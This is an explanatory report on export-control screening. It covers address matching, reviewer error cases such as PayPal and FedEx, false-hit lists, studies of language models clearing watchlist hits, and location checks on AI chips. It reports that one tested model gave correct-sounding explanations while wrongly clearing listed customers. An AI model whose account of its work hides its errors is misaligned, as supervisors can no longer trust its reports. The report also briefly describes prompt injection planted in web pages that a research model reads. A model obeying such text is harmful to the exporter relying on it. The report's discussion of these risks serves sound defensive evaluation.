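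BIS illustrates this with fictitious addresses in Hong Kong, where exporters often have to compare suites, floors and building names. It considers each of the pairs below a match. The last column gives each pair's edit-distance similarity, calculated with "Hong Kong" included and punctuation deleted.

| First address | Second address | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Hopewell Building, 123 Queens Road East | Hopewell Building, 123 Queens Street East | 90% |
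| Suite 3, 4/F, 123 Main Street | Room 03, 4th Floor, 123 Main Street | 70% |
| Suite 2, Commodore Building, 123 FaYuen Street | Suite 2, Commodore Building, 123 Fa-Yuan Street | 98% |
| Room 4, 10/F, Commodore Building, 123 FaYuen Street, Mongkok | Room 4, 10/F, 123 FaYuen Street, Mongkok | 71% |

Two of the four address pairs would score below a threshold of 80, although BIS considers the addresses in each pair the same. By contrast, "Suite 3, 4/F, 128 Main Street" is 97% similar to the same suite at number 123, although the two are probably in different buildings. In all of BIS's examples, the street, floor and room numbers stay the same. A reviewer should therefore compare the numbers first and give less weight to whether the order says "suite" or "room".

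OFAC is less strict than BIS about addresses. It notes that many businesses can share an address, so even an exact address match may not be enough to indicate a potential match. The two agencies are partly answering different questions. BIS's rule is about whether two addresses are the same place, which doesn't settle whether two companies are the same firm.

Suppose an invented customer, Harbour Peak Trading, has the same address as a listed firm. BIS treats this as a red flag too. The exporter must do enough research to verify that Harbour Peak is not the listed firm under another name, and that it does not intend to pass the goods on to that firm. Separate directors and phone numbers help show that the two firms are distinct, but the exporter also needs to know what Harbour Peak will do with the goods.

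The result is different when BIS has listed the address itself as an "Address with High Diversion Risk". The licence requirement in that entry then applies whenever a purchaser, consignee or end user is at the address, even if the reviewer can show that Harbour Peak is an honest company. BIS warns that small differences between addresses matter more in such cases. If the customer is also on the Entity List under its own name, the stricter of the two licence requirements applies.

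Exporters can search the Consolidated Screening List for an address by leaving the name field blank, turning off fuzzy name search and typing the address in the address field.

### Who makes the decision

Large institutions usually let front-line staff clear easy hits and send the rest to a specialist. At the University of North Carolina, staff in each department do the first review, and the Export Compliance Office handles harder cases. The first reviewer may clear a hit if a person has matched a ship or company, or if the match lacks a first or last name. The reviewer may also clear a hit on a person if the date of birth, nationality, passport number or address differs.

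The university is more cautious about matches to companies. Its software gives each alert a level, and first reviewers may clear a level 1 alert if the listed organisation is not the one being screened. They must send any higher-level alert to the Export Compliance Office for confirmation. If the same false match keeps coming up, the office can issue a "blanket advisory opinion" that covers it. Staff must also consult the office before any dealings with a comprehensively sanctioned country.

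Fixed rules make the first review quick and consistent, but some could clear a listed person. The university treats two legal surnames as one and tells reviewers to clear a match that contains only one of them. If a visitor gives his name as Juan García López and the list entry is Juan García, the rule clears him, even though the entry may omit the second surname. An address is also weaker evidence than a date of birth, because people move. The procedure follows the order of OFAC's 2015 steps, and OFAC's newer wording would give reviewers a reason to look further.

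If details are missing, the export office at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, may ask university staff for a visitor's date of birth. It often finds enough information in the visitor's CV or visa request form. A manufacturer has more trouble getting such details, because a purchasing clerk in another country is unlikely to provide a passport number when ordering a server.

Neither university publishes how long its reviews take, how many reviewers it has or how often they are wrong. No other exporter appears to publish an error rate either. At the five to ten minutes per hit that Descartes suggests, a person reviewing for seven hours a day could handle 42 to 84 hits. Few universities could spare anyone for that, given the small export control teams in Nelson's survey.

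### Clearing by habit

A hit protects the exporter only if the reviewer recognises a true match. The share of listed parties that the whole process catches is:

overall recall = software recall × share of true matches that reviewers recognise

If the software flags 95% of listed parties and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the exporter catches only about two-thirds. Better software could raise this to 70% at most.

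Reviewers can miss a true match repeatedly, as they did with Kursad Zafer Cire, a customer of the payments company PayPal. The State Department designated him on 12 January 2009 under an order against people who spread weapons of mass destruction. PayPal's filter was not working properly and failed to flag his account for about six months. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015* (2015) describes how reviewers then missed the match.

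The filter flagged the account five times between 30 July and 16 November 2009, and each time a different employee dismissed the alert without asking for more information. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with PayPal, the first employee thought the alert was only meant to confirm Cire's name and address. The next four took their alerts for duplicates of ones that colleagues had already dismissed.

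On the sixth alert, in February 2013, an employee followed the procedure by restricting the account and asking for documents. Cire sent a copy of his passport, which showed the same date and place of birth as the listed person's, but the employee misunderstood the reason for the alert and cleared him again. PayPal blocked the account after a seventh alert in April.

PayPal processed 136 transactions for Cire, worth $7,091.77. It agreed to pay $7,658,300 to settle these and 350 other apparent violations. OFAC calculated the settlement from a base penalty of about $17.02 million. The Cire transactions accounted for $17 million of that, largely because OFAC judged PayPal's conduct reckless.

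Repeated alerts should make such failures very unlikely. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of missing a true match and judged it independently, all six reviewers would miss it less than once in a thousand cases. PayPal's reviewers lost this protection by relying on one another's decisions. An exporter can restore some of it by having the second reviewer decide before seeing what the first one wrote.

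Psychologists have found that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that many such misses were hasty responses, which volunteers corrected when they could change their last answer.

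These experiments tested quick decisions about pictures, while a reviewer reads two records and may spend minutes on them, so the 30% figure can't be applied to screening. The results still make it plausible that reviewers miss more true matches when nearly every hit is false. Wolfe and colleagues also reported in 2007 that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. An exporter could try something similar by placing invented true matches among the ordinary hits and telling reviewers promptly when they miss one. This would also let the exporter estimate its reviewers' error rate.

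### Refusing to be safe

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a legitimate order because refusing seems safe. Clearing a listed party may cost the company millions, while an employee who turns away an innocent customer loses a sale and probably faces no investigation. But refusing every hit could turn away hundreds of innocent customers for each listed party stopped.

In June 2019, a few weeks after BIS put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on the Entity List, a writer for the technology magazine PCMag tried to send a used Huawei phone that the magazine already had from Britain to a colleague in New York. The writer named the model on the shipping form, according to Android Police's *FedEx is apparently refusing to even ship Huawei phones to the US* (2019). The British carrier Parcelforce took the parcel out of the country, and FedEx received it in the United States. Five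 hours later it was on its way back, with a note giving the US government's dispute with Huawei as the reason.

The Entity List restricts supplies to Huawei, but it doesn't prevent a magazine from posting a Huawei phone to its own office. Android Authority's *FedEx refuses to deliver HUAWEI phone in US* (2019) prints a statement in which FedEx apologised for an "operational error". A FedEx representative told Digital Trends that there was no ban on shipping Huawei products. CDRinfo's *FedEx Says Huawei Mail Ban Was a Mistake* (2019) reports that FedEx would deliver Huawei products to any address except those of Huawei and its listed affiliates.

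It is unclear who made the mistake. Caixin Global's *FedEx Rejects Package With Huawei Phone Sent to US From UK* (2019) reports that FedEx confirmed the phone had gone back to the sender, but denied writing the note and said a third-party handler probably had. None of these reports establishes whether screening software flagged the parcel or someone saw the word "Huawei" on the form. In either case, checking the parties' identities would have settled the matter, since the sender and the recipient both worked for PCMag.

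FedEx had already apologised for another incident, in which it misrouted what it called "a small number of Huawei packages" (*FedEx apologizes after 'misrouting' Huawei parcels*). It said no outside party had asked it to divert them. FedEx was moving 15 million shipments a day at the time, and most senders can't attract as much attention as a technology magazine, so two publicised incidents are little evidence of how often it refused legitimate parcels.

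### False-hit lists

Reviewing the same innocent customer at every order wastes time. If the Hamburg company orders once a month and the manufacturer screens each order twice, the same hit appears 24 times a year. Many companies therefore keep a *false-hit list*, a record of hits that reviewers have already judged false. Some call it a whitelist or good-guy list.

When the reviewer clears Baltic Orion Elektronik, the system adds the company to the false-hit list. At the next order, the software calculates the same score of 91 and finds the earlier decision. It then suppresses the alert, and the order goes ahead without a review.

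How safe it is to suppress alerts for a cleared customer depends on what the system stores. The simplest method stores only the customer and suppresses any alert that the customer's name produces. Suppose BIS later discovers that the Hamburg company has been passing servers to Russia and adds it to the Entity List. The name now scores 100 against the new entry, but the software suppresses that alert too. The exporter misses a real match that the software correctly detected, because the customer was cleared earlier.

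A better method stores the customer together with the list entry the reviewer compared it with. An alert from a new entry would go to a reviewer, because nobody has compared the customer with that entry. But BIS might instead add the Hamburg address to the existing St Petersburg entry, so the system also has to store the entry's details at the time of the decision and bring the alert back when they change.

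OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* (October 2015) calls false-hit lists "a common and legitimate practice" and suggests four controls. Sanctions compliance staff should help write the rules for the false-hit list, oversee it and review it periodically. When OFAC adds or changes an SDN entry that resembles someone on the false-hit list, the software should not automatically suppress the resulting alert. The company should update the false-hit list when sanctions rules change. A meaningful change in a direct customer's details, such as a new owner, address or line of business, should trigger a new review.

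A case that OFAC published on the same day, in *Enforcement Information for October 21, 2015* (2015), shows why the third control is needed. One customer of M&I Bank, a US bank that later became part of BMO Harris, was a carpet seller with "Persian" in its name. The name kept producing alerts, so the bank put the company on its false-hit list in May 2009. At the time, a general licence allowed Americans to import Iranian carpets. OFAC revoked that licence in September 2010, but the bank left the company on the list.

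In February and March 2011, M&I sent six transfers worth $67,357 to pay for Iranian carpets. No one had added the carpet company to a sanctions list, so comparing the customer with new list entries would not have helped. Another bank stopped the first transfer and asked about it. An M&I employee then learned what the payment was for but didn't tell the compliance department, and M&I sent five more. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation without a fine.

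The New York branch of Banco do Brasil made a similar mistake with Isfahan, a Brazilian importer that shares its name with an Iranian city. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 4, 2015* (2015), the branch put the company on its "Good Guy Exception List" in June 2010. The branch relied on the company's spoken assurance that it did not trade with Iran, although the company's business included importing carpets. The software then cleared three transfers that were partly for Iranian goods.

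In October 2011 another US bank asked about a fourth transfer. The branch obtained a barely legible copy of the invoice and decided that it didn't mention Iran. The other bank found a mention of Iran on the same invoice and rejected the payment. The branch still processed three more transfers. Its software stopped two of them because the customer's address differed from the one on the exception list, the kind of change OFAC's fourth control is meant to catch. But employees released both without asking for more information, in one case because they relied on their earlier reading of the invoice. The branch paid $139,500 to settle the case.

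For the Hamburg customer, the manufacturer should therefore store the register extract and a date for the next review with the decision. If the Petersens later sell the company to a Russian buyer, its name and address may stay the same, and the software would then not raise the alert again. The manufacturer would learn of the sale only by checking the register again.

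## Language models as a second reader

A human reviewer knows that "Ins." in an insurer's name means "Insurance", and that 12 and 14 on the same street are different addresses. Fuzzy matching can't use such knowledge unless someone writes a rule for it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, pick up much of it from their training text. An exporter could use one to score pairs of names in place of fuzzy matching, or to review the hits from fuzzy matching. In tests published since 2025, both uses removed many false matches, but the models also cleared some listed parties.

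### The Federal Reserve study

In the Federal Reserve Board study with the Mellat names, Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. The entries came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers paired each entry with an unrelated one, a similar one belonging to someone else, a plausible variant and an exact copy, which gave 2,756 pairs for each model to score. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the similar entries and the variants in batches of about 25, and the researchers checked them.

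The test covered eight models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon. The prompt gave examples of likely matches and non-matches, then asked for the model's confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the two entries were the same. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

The best conventional method was the *weighted ratio*, a RapidFuzz method that runs several fuzzy comparisons and keeps the highest score after small penalties. On average, over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the weighted ratio and found 11% more true ones. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false matches and also found 11% more true ones.

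The models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method did on raw text. Cleaning the text and expanding abbreviations cut that lead to about 17%, and switching to the weighted ratio cut it to 11%. An exporter can therefore get much of the improvement in recall from a good list of abbreviations. The models' reduction in false matches hardly changed, because expanding abbreviations doesn't separate names like "Mellat" and "Mellot".

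### Scores near 0 and 100

The language models gave most of the similar but different entries a score between 0 and 10, and most of the true variants a score between 90 and 100. Fuzzy scores were spread much more evenly, probably because edit distance only counts how many characters differ, while the models had to judge whether two entries were the same.

The language models gave so few scores in the middle that raising the threshold from 80 to 95 reclassified few pairs. Their recall stayed steady over that range, while the fuzzy methods' recall fell sharply. An exporter using a language model could therefore set a high threshold without losing many true matches.

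The drawback is that the threshold is no longer much use for correcting mistakes. If a fuzzy method scores a listed party at 78, an exporter can recover the match by lowering the threshold to 75. If a language model wrongly scores it at 5, no practical threshold will recover the match. The study also did not test the scores as probabilities, so a score of 95 does not necessarily mean a 95% probability of a match.

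### The cascade

Language models are slow. The larger ones took an average of 180 seconds to score 400 pairs one after another, compared with about seven milliseconds for the fuzzy methods. At that speed, the 684,000 comparisons for the server sale to Warsaw would take about three and a half days instead of 12 seconds.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a *cascade*, which sends only the uncertain pairs to a language model:

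1. If the two entries are identical, the score is 100.
2. Otherwise, the software calculates the weighted ratio. Below 45 the final score is 0, and above 98 it is 100.
3. A language model scores every pair in between.

Both Mellat names fall between the two bounds, so the language model would decide them. The table gives the average time for 400 pairs.

| System | Larger models | Smaller models |
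|---|---|---|
| Language model scores every pair | 180 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Cascade, average of the four models | 99 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Cascade, fastest model | 49 seconds | 46 seconds |

The cascade was about as accurate as sending every pair to a model. With the larger models, it cut the running time by only 45%, probably because the test contained so many close pairs. Most pairs in a real screening run have little in common, so fuzzy matching would settle a much larger share. Even so, if it left 1% of the 684,000 comparisons unsettled, a larger model would need about 50 minutes to check them one at a time.

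Exporters could avoid this by sending the model only the hits above their usual threshold. At the same speed, 1,500 hits a month would take about 11 minutes. But a model used this way can only remove hits, so it can't find the extra 11% of true matches, which the fuzzy method scored too low to become hits.

### How far this carries to exporters

The study suits exporters better than research on bank customers does because it covers company names and addresses, which are mostly what exporters screen. Its choice of countries suits them less well. Allen and Hatfield chose countries where they felt able to check names, which left out China, Russia, Iran and the Arab countries. They also left out personal names because OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them.

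The pairs were synthetic, and GPT-4o wrote the difficult ones. The researchers left it out of the main comparison to avoid favouring it, but developers train other models on much of the same text. Those models may therefore recognise GPT-4o's variants more easily than a real clerk's mistakes.

The researchers also chose the bounds of 45 and 98 using results on their own test data. Bounds chosen this way tend to do worse on new data. A listed company that orders under an unrelated trading name might score below 45, and the cascade would rule it out before the language model scored it.

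The 92% reduction is also unlikely to apply to every kind of false match. Many of an exporter's false matches involve people with identical names, and a model that receives only the names cannot tell them apart. Even if the figure applied to the invented exporter with 2,000 false hits, 160 would remain alongside about five true matches, so 97% of the remaining hits would still be false.

### Newer tests of matching

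Newer models have replaced the eight in the Federal Reserve study, and a larger test now exists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, most of them real pairs that OpenSanctions' analysts had judged by hand. Besides names, the records often include birth dates, identity numbers and addresses. One pair describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, one from Lahore and the other from Attock. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although the men's identity numbers and fathers' names differ.

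The researchers ranked the systems by F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of claimed matches that are true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rule-based matcher. But F1 gives missed and false matches equal weight, while exporters fear a missed match far more than a false one. The next table shows the two errors separately, using the researchers' results for each system when run without example pairs or tuned prompts.

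| System | True matches missed | Different pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 3% |

The rule-based matcher missed the fewest true matches in this table because OpenSanctions sets its threshold very low and relies on analysts to remove the false ones. In the Federal Reserve study, by contrast, language models found more true matches than fuzzy methods, probably because that study used fuzzy thresholds of 80 and above. A loose fuzzy filter followed by a language model could combine the strengths of both.

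Claude Opus 4.5 missed far more true matches than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model was not always safer. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Pro may be due to chance, because the researchers tested GPT-5.2 Pro on only 800 pairs. A third of the pairs were automatic merges, which are always true matches and so raise every system's F1.

The models erred mainly on names in different scripts and on small errors such as a birth date that is off by one day. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the first problem, using 601 pairs of names. The model recognised 35.1% of the pairs that belonged to the same person when the Marathi names were in Latin letters, but 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. Larger models may do much better, but an exporter with Chinese or Arabic customers should test them on those names first.

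Training a model specifically to match names might help. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) first trained a model to break Indian personal names into their parts, then to decide whether two names matched. They report high precision on Indian identity records.

A language model that scores candidate matches cannot identify companies that the earlier search step missed. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested how well software links companies in the same corporate group. The search step missed 93.2% of the linked pairs whose names gave no sign of the link, even when it compared sounds, other company details or embeddings. Exporters still need ownership records to find the unlisted subsidiaries of blocked companies.

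### Clearing hits under a written policy

Reviewing a hit takes more than comparing two names. Huyut tested three open models, which a bank can run on its own computers, on the hits from the experiment with synthetic Turkish customers. Each model received the customer's name, birth date and nationality, the full list entry and a 291-word policy. The policy allowed a model to clear a hit only on clear evidence, such as a birth date that conflicted with every date on the list or a truly different name. Spelling variants and swapped days and months did not count as clear evidence.

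Fuzzy matching had flagged 1,653 customers who were not on the list. A simple rule that compared birth dates cleared all but 298, which were left for a specialist to review. The three language models left 206, 86 and 7. They did better because they could detect a different surname, which the date rule ignored. However, they also cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed customers whom the software had correctly flagged.

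Huyut decided in advance that a model would pass if its miss rate was shown to be no more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed, but only because of a bug in the program that generated the customers. It had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule was right to clear them under the policy. With those 21 excluded, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 17 to 24 of 1,097 listed customers, and none of the models passed.

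DeepSeek's model erred mostly by treating small date differences as conflicts, and Google's Gemma by treating spelling variants as different names. When Alibaba's Qwen erred, it usually described the evidence correctly but still cleared the customer, so a supervisor who read only its explanation would find nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests using ordinary code for the birth dates and a model only for the name, and sending every doubtful case to a person. That design is untested. Exporters would also have to adapt it because companies have no birth dates, though registration numbers could replace them where the list entry includes one. The models were of moderate size and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so better ones might make fewer mistakes.

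### A deployed system at TikTok Pay

TikTok's payment service uses a language model to review actual watchlist hits. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called ARIA, which decides whether a new user is the person on a watchlist. After reaching a first answer, ARIA answers a set of questions about its own reasoning and rates its confidence. If the rating is low or moderate, it asks a compliance expert. It stores the expert's answer with the date and marks any older guidance that contradicts it as outdated.

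The researchers tested ARIA on 11,846 hits in the order they arrived. Of these, 156 were true matches and 98.7% were false, close to SentiLink's estimate for older screening products. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the versions built on GPT-4o.

| Questions to experts | True matches missed, of 156 | False matches not cleared, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GPT-4o) | 46 | about 4,050 |
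| 50 | 31 | about 3,330 |
| 1,000 | 17 | about 2,310 |
| 3,121 | 9 | about 1,390 |

ARIA missed nine true matches even with no limit on its questions, which covered roughly a quarter of the hits. That would be a poor result for an exporter relying on it alone. ARIA took less than half a minute per hit, compared with about 12 minutes for experts. The paper gives the human experts a perfect score, probably because their decisions served as the answer key, so the score doesn't show whether they made mistakes too.

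### Gathering evidence and drafting the decision

A model can also do the research and leave the decision to a person. For the invented Hamburg radio maker, it could fetch the commercial register extract, compare the directors and draft the note for the file. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built a program that searches the web for damaging news about a person, reads the documents and calculates a risk score. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that drafts decisions on money-laundering alerts, while investigators remain accountable for the outcome. Each draft includes cited evidence, a statement of uncertainty and a note of what missing information would change the result.

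*How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes how OpenSanctions uses two models to find duplicate records in its own database. One proposes a decision and the other looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician that matched on name, birth month and ethnicity. The second flagged that one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's. But the models have also had trouble recognising that a defence minister can later become prime minister.

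Web research also exposes the model to *prompt injection*, which is text placed in a page to influence the model. OpenSanctions expects someone to plant such text in an official biography sooner or later. The risk is greater for exporters because much of their evidence comes from the customer's own website and documents. The model should take identity details from an official register wherever possible, and a reviewer should be able to open every source it cites.

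### Automatic clearance or a responsible person

One argument for letting software clear hits on its own is that people make mistakes. Six PayPal employees in turn dismissed alerts about the same listed customer. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) names poor alert handling as a common cause of reported breaches. At one bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation step. If an exporter's reviewers recognise only 70% of true matches, a model that recognises 98% would be safer as well as faster.

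Raising the threshold is also a form of automatic clearance. In the invented threshold test, going from 80 to 85 removed 800 hits a month without anyone reviewing them. A model that cleared the same hits would at least record a reason for each one.

However, the exporter is liable for a forbidden sale no matter how the hit was cleared. A reviewer may misread a single date, but a model that treats a swapped day and month as a conflict is likely to do so on every order from every customer with that error. There is also no good comparison between models and reviewers, because none of these studies tested both on the same hits against an independent answer key.

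Requiring a person to approve every decision isn't enough by itself, because someone who approves hundreds of drafts a day will probably come to trust them. It may be safer to have the model clear fewer hits and give the reviewer more time for the rest. On the present evidence, exporters can reasonably let ordinary code clear hits that match a person to a ship, and use a model to sort and research the others. It would be premature to let a model clear similar company names without review, since even the better results include a miss rate of one or two in a hundred.

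### Validation and records

Financial regulators accept AI in this work but hold the firm responsible. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA)'s *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) encourages banks to use AI but states that responsibility "remains firmly with senior management and Boards". Banks must be able to explain how their models work and how they check the results. For sanctions screening, the HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026) calls for transparent logic, quality checks and testing by independent experts.

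A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 2027. According to Huyut, it will allow automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer only with "meaningful human intervention", and will let customers ask for an explanation. It is not settled whether clearing a single hit counts as such a decision.

US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the new guidance excludes generative AI and that the agencies have promised to ask for comments on the subject. The guidance is also not binding, according to OCC (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still need their own controls.

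These rules are for financial firms, but exporters face the same problem of proving that a model works. Huyut recommends that people check a sample of the hits a model has cleared, since any listed parties it missed will be among them. For most exporters, such a sample would contain none. If five of 2,000 hits are true matches and the model wrongly clears 2% of true matches, it will clear about one in every ten such batches. Past decisions are little help either, because they may contain no true matches to test the model on. Of the UK firms that told the FCA they screened automatically or repeatedly, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

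The exporter therefore has to plant altered names of listed parties among the hits, as in the tests of thresholds and reviewers. For each real decision, it should record the customer data, the list entry, the prompt, the answer and the exact model version. Suppliers often replace models, and the exporter needs to repeat the test each time they do.

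## What a chip location alert shows and who receives it

Restricted-party screening checks only the names an exporter has at the time of a sale. A buyer can honestly pass every check and resell the goods a year later to someone the exporter has never heard of. For AI chips, Nvidia and Congress are therefore turning to checks after export, which test whether a chip is still where it is supposed to be. A *location alert* is a notice that a check has not confirmed this. It may be based only on a missing or slow reply, without even the resemblance to a listed party that produces a name hit.

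### Chips that move after a clean sale

Suppose the distributor in Rotterdam, the forwarder and the data-centre company outside Warsaw all clear screening, and the manufacturer ships the servers. Eight months later the Warsaw company sells them to a broker, who sends them on to Shenzhen. The manufacturer screened everyone it knew about, and rescreening its customers whenever a list changes won't reveal the resale, because neither the broker nor the final buyer is in its records.

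AI chips often change hands several times in ordinary trade. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise describes chips passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way to the end user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks. However, it has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

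Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge supercomputers. The figure is very uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have revealed just over ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research group, have used statistical models to estimate the rest, and the result depends heavily on how much smuggling they assume is still hidden:

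total = detected chips ÷ (1 − hidden share)

In a hypothetical case where investigators detected 50,000 smuggled chips, the total number smuggled would be 100,000 if they missed half and 500,000 if they missed 90%.

The evidence that smuggling continues is better than the evidence of its scale. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the non-profit research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. It covers purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

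### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to find a chip, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from a think tank on AI policy, compared the alternatives and found methods based on delay the most promising. They work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message containing a new random number.
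2. The chip signs the message with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance from which a reply could have arrived in that time.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so the calculation is:

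maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a signal takes 1 millisecond to travel from the server to the chip and back, the chip is within about 100 km of the server, but its exact location is still unknown. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied the method, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

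The table applies the formula to a chip that should be near Warsaw, with a landmark in the city.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | In or near Warsaw |
| 8 ms | 800 km | Warsaw, Berlin or Minsk |
| 35 ms | 3,500 km | Most of Europe, but not China |
| 90 ms | 9,000 km | Warsaw, Beijing or Shenzhen |
| No reply | No limit | Anywhere |

A fast reply shows that the chip is near, because nothing can make the signal arrive too early, but a slow reply can also result from network congestion. If the Warsaw data centre is 40 km from the landmark, a signal in a straight cable needs only 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip. Seven milliseconds of congestion would add 700 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, even if the chip had not moved.

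A contributor to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online discussion of the method, worries that congestion will cause false positives. The contributor points out that congestion changes with traffic, so a fixed allowance for it will often be wrong. There are many other innocent causes, such as a cable that takes a long detour or an overloaded landmark. If no reply arrives at all, the operator may have switched the server off for repair, or a new firewall rule may be blocking the message.

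The method's accuracy also varies with the number of landmarks nearby and the quality of the regional network, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a separate document with the same title as the IAPS paper. The document draws on interviews with seven professors and cites a 2022 study in which the median error was under 100 km. A chip in a country with few landmarks could produce more alerts than one in Frankfurt, even if both are where they should be.

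### In Warsaw, or just not in China?

The number of false alerts also depends on what the chip's owner has to prove. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let owners prove that a chip is not in China, which is much easier than proving that it is in a particular building. The nearest part of China is more than 4,000 km from Warsaw, so a reply to the Warsaw landmark within 40 milliseconds would show that the chip is outside China. The chip delayed by congestion would pass this test easily but would fail a test that allowed only 2 milliseconds.

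Alerts are harder to interpret closer to China. Singapore is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about 19 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have about 1.5 milliseconds. False alerts are therefore likely to be most common in the places where it is easiest to move chips into China, and investigators can't dismiss alerts there as network trouble.

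### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways of checking a chip's location in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026): physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timed replies (which they call ping-based location verification) and methods that estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

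Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's interview that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods with the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This is strong support for ping-based checks, but the scenarios all come from the researchers' own model, and no one yet has years of real alerts to compare it with.

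The number of diverted chips found per dollar also leaves out how many correctly located chips a method would flag. Two systems could find the same 50 diverted chips at the same cost to the companies running them, while one raised 100 alerts and the other 10,000. To tell them apart, BIS would need to know the share of correctly located chips that produce an alert, which is the equivalent of the false-alarm rate in name screening.

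CSET treats alerts as leads for investigators rather than proof of smuggling. The alerts could help BIS decide where to look and which rules to tighten, and would make smuggling more expensive, though Feldgoise calls the size of the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET also sees serious limitations in ping-based checks and wants physical inspections to supplement them, especially when following up on suspected cases. IAPS also expects regulators to use location data to focus their investigations.

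### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for reporting where its chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that it lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. BIS uses the resulting records in its audits.

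The tool therefore has at least two audiences. The data-centre operator can use its records to show Nvidia that the chips are in place, and BIS can examine them in an audit. Stanciuc does not describe a system that notifies BIS each time a single chip fails to report. An auditor looking at months of records together can see that a gap coincided with a power cut, whereas an official who receives a notice about one missing chip would have to ask why it had not reported.

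Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. The smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number. The new requirement will increase coverage, but as announced it applies only to companies that rent out computing power. The Warsaw company would have to use the tool if it rented its servers to other firms, but a Polish car maker that bought the same servers for its own engineers would not.

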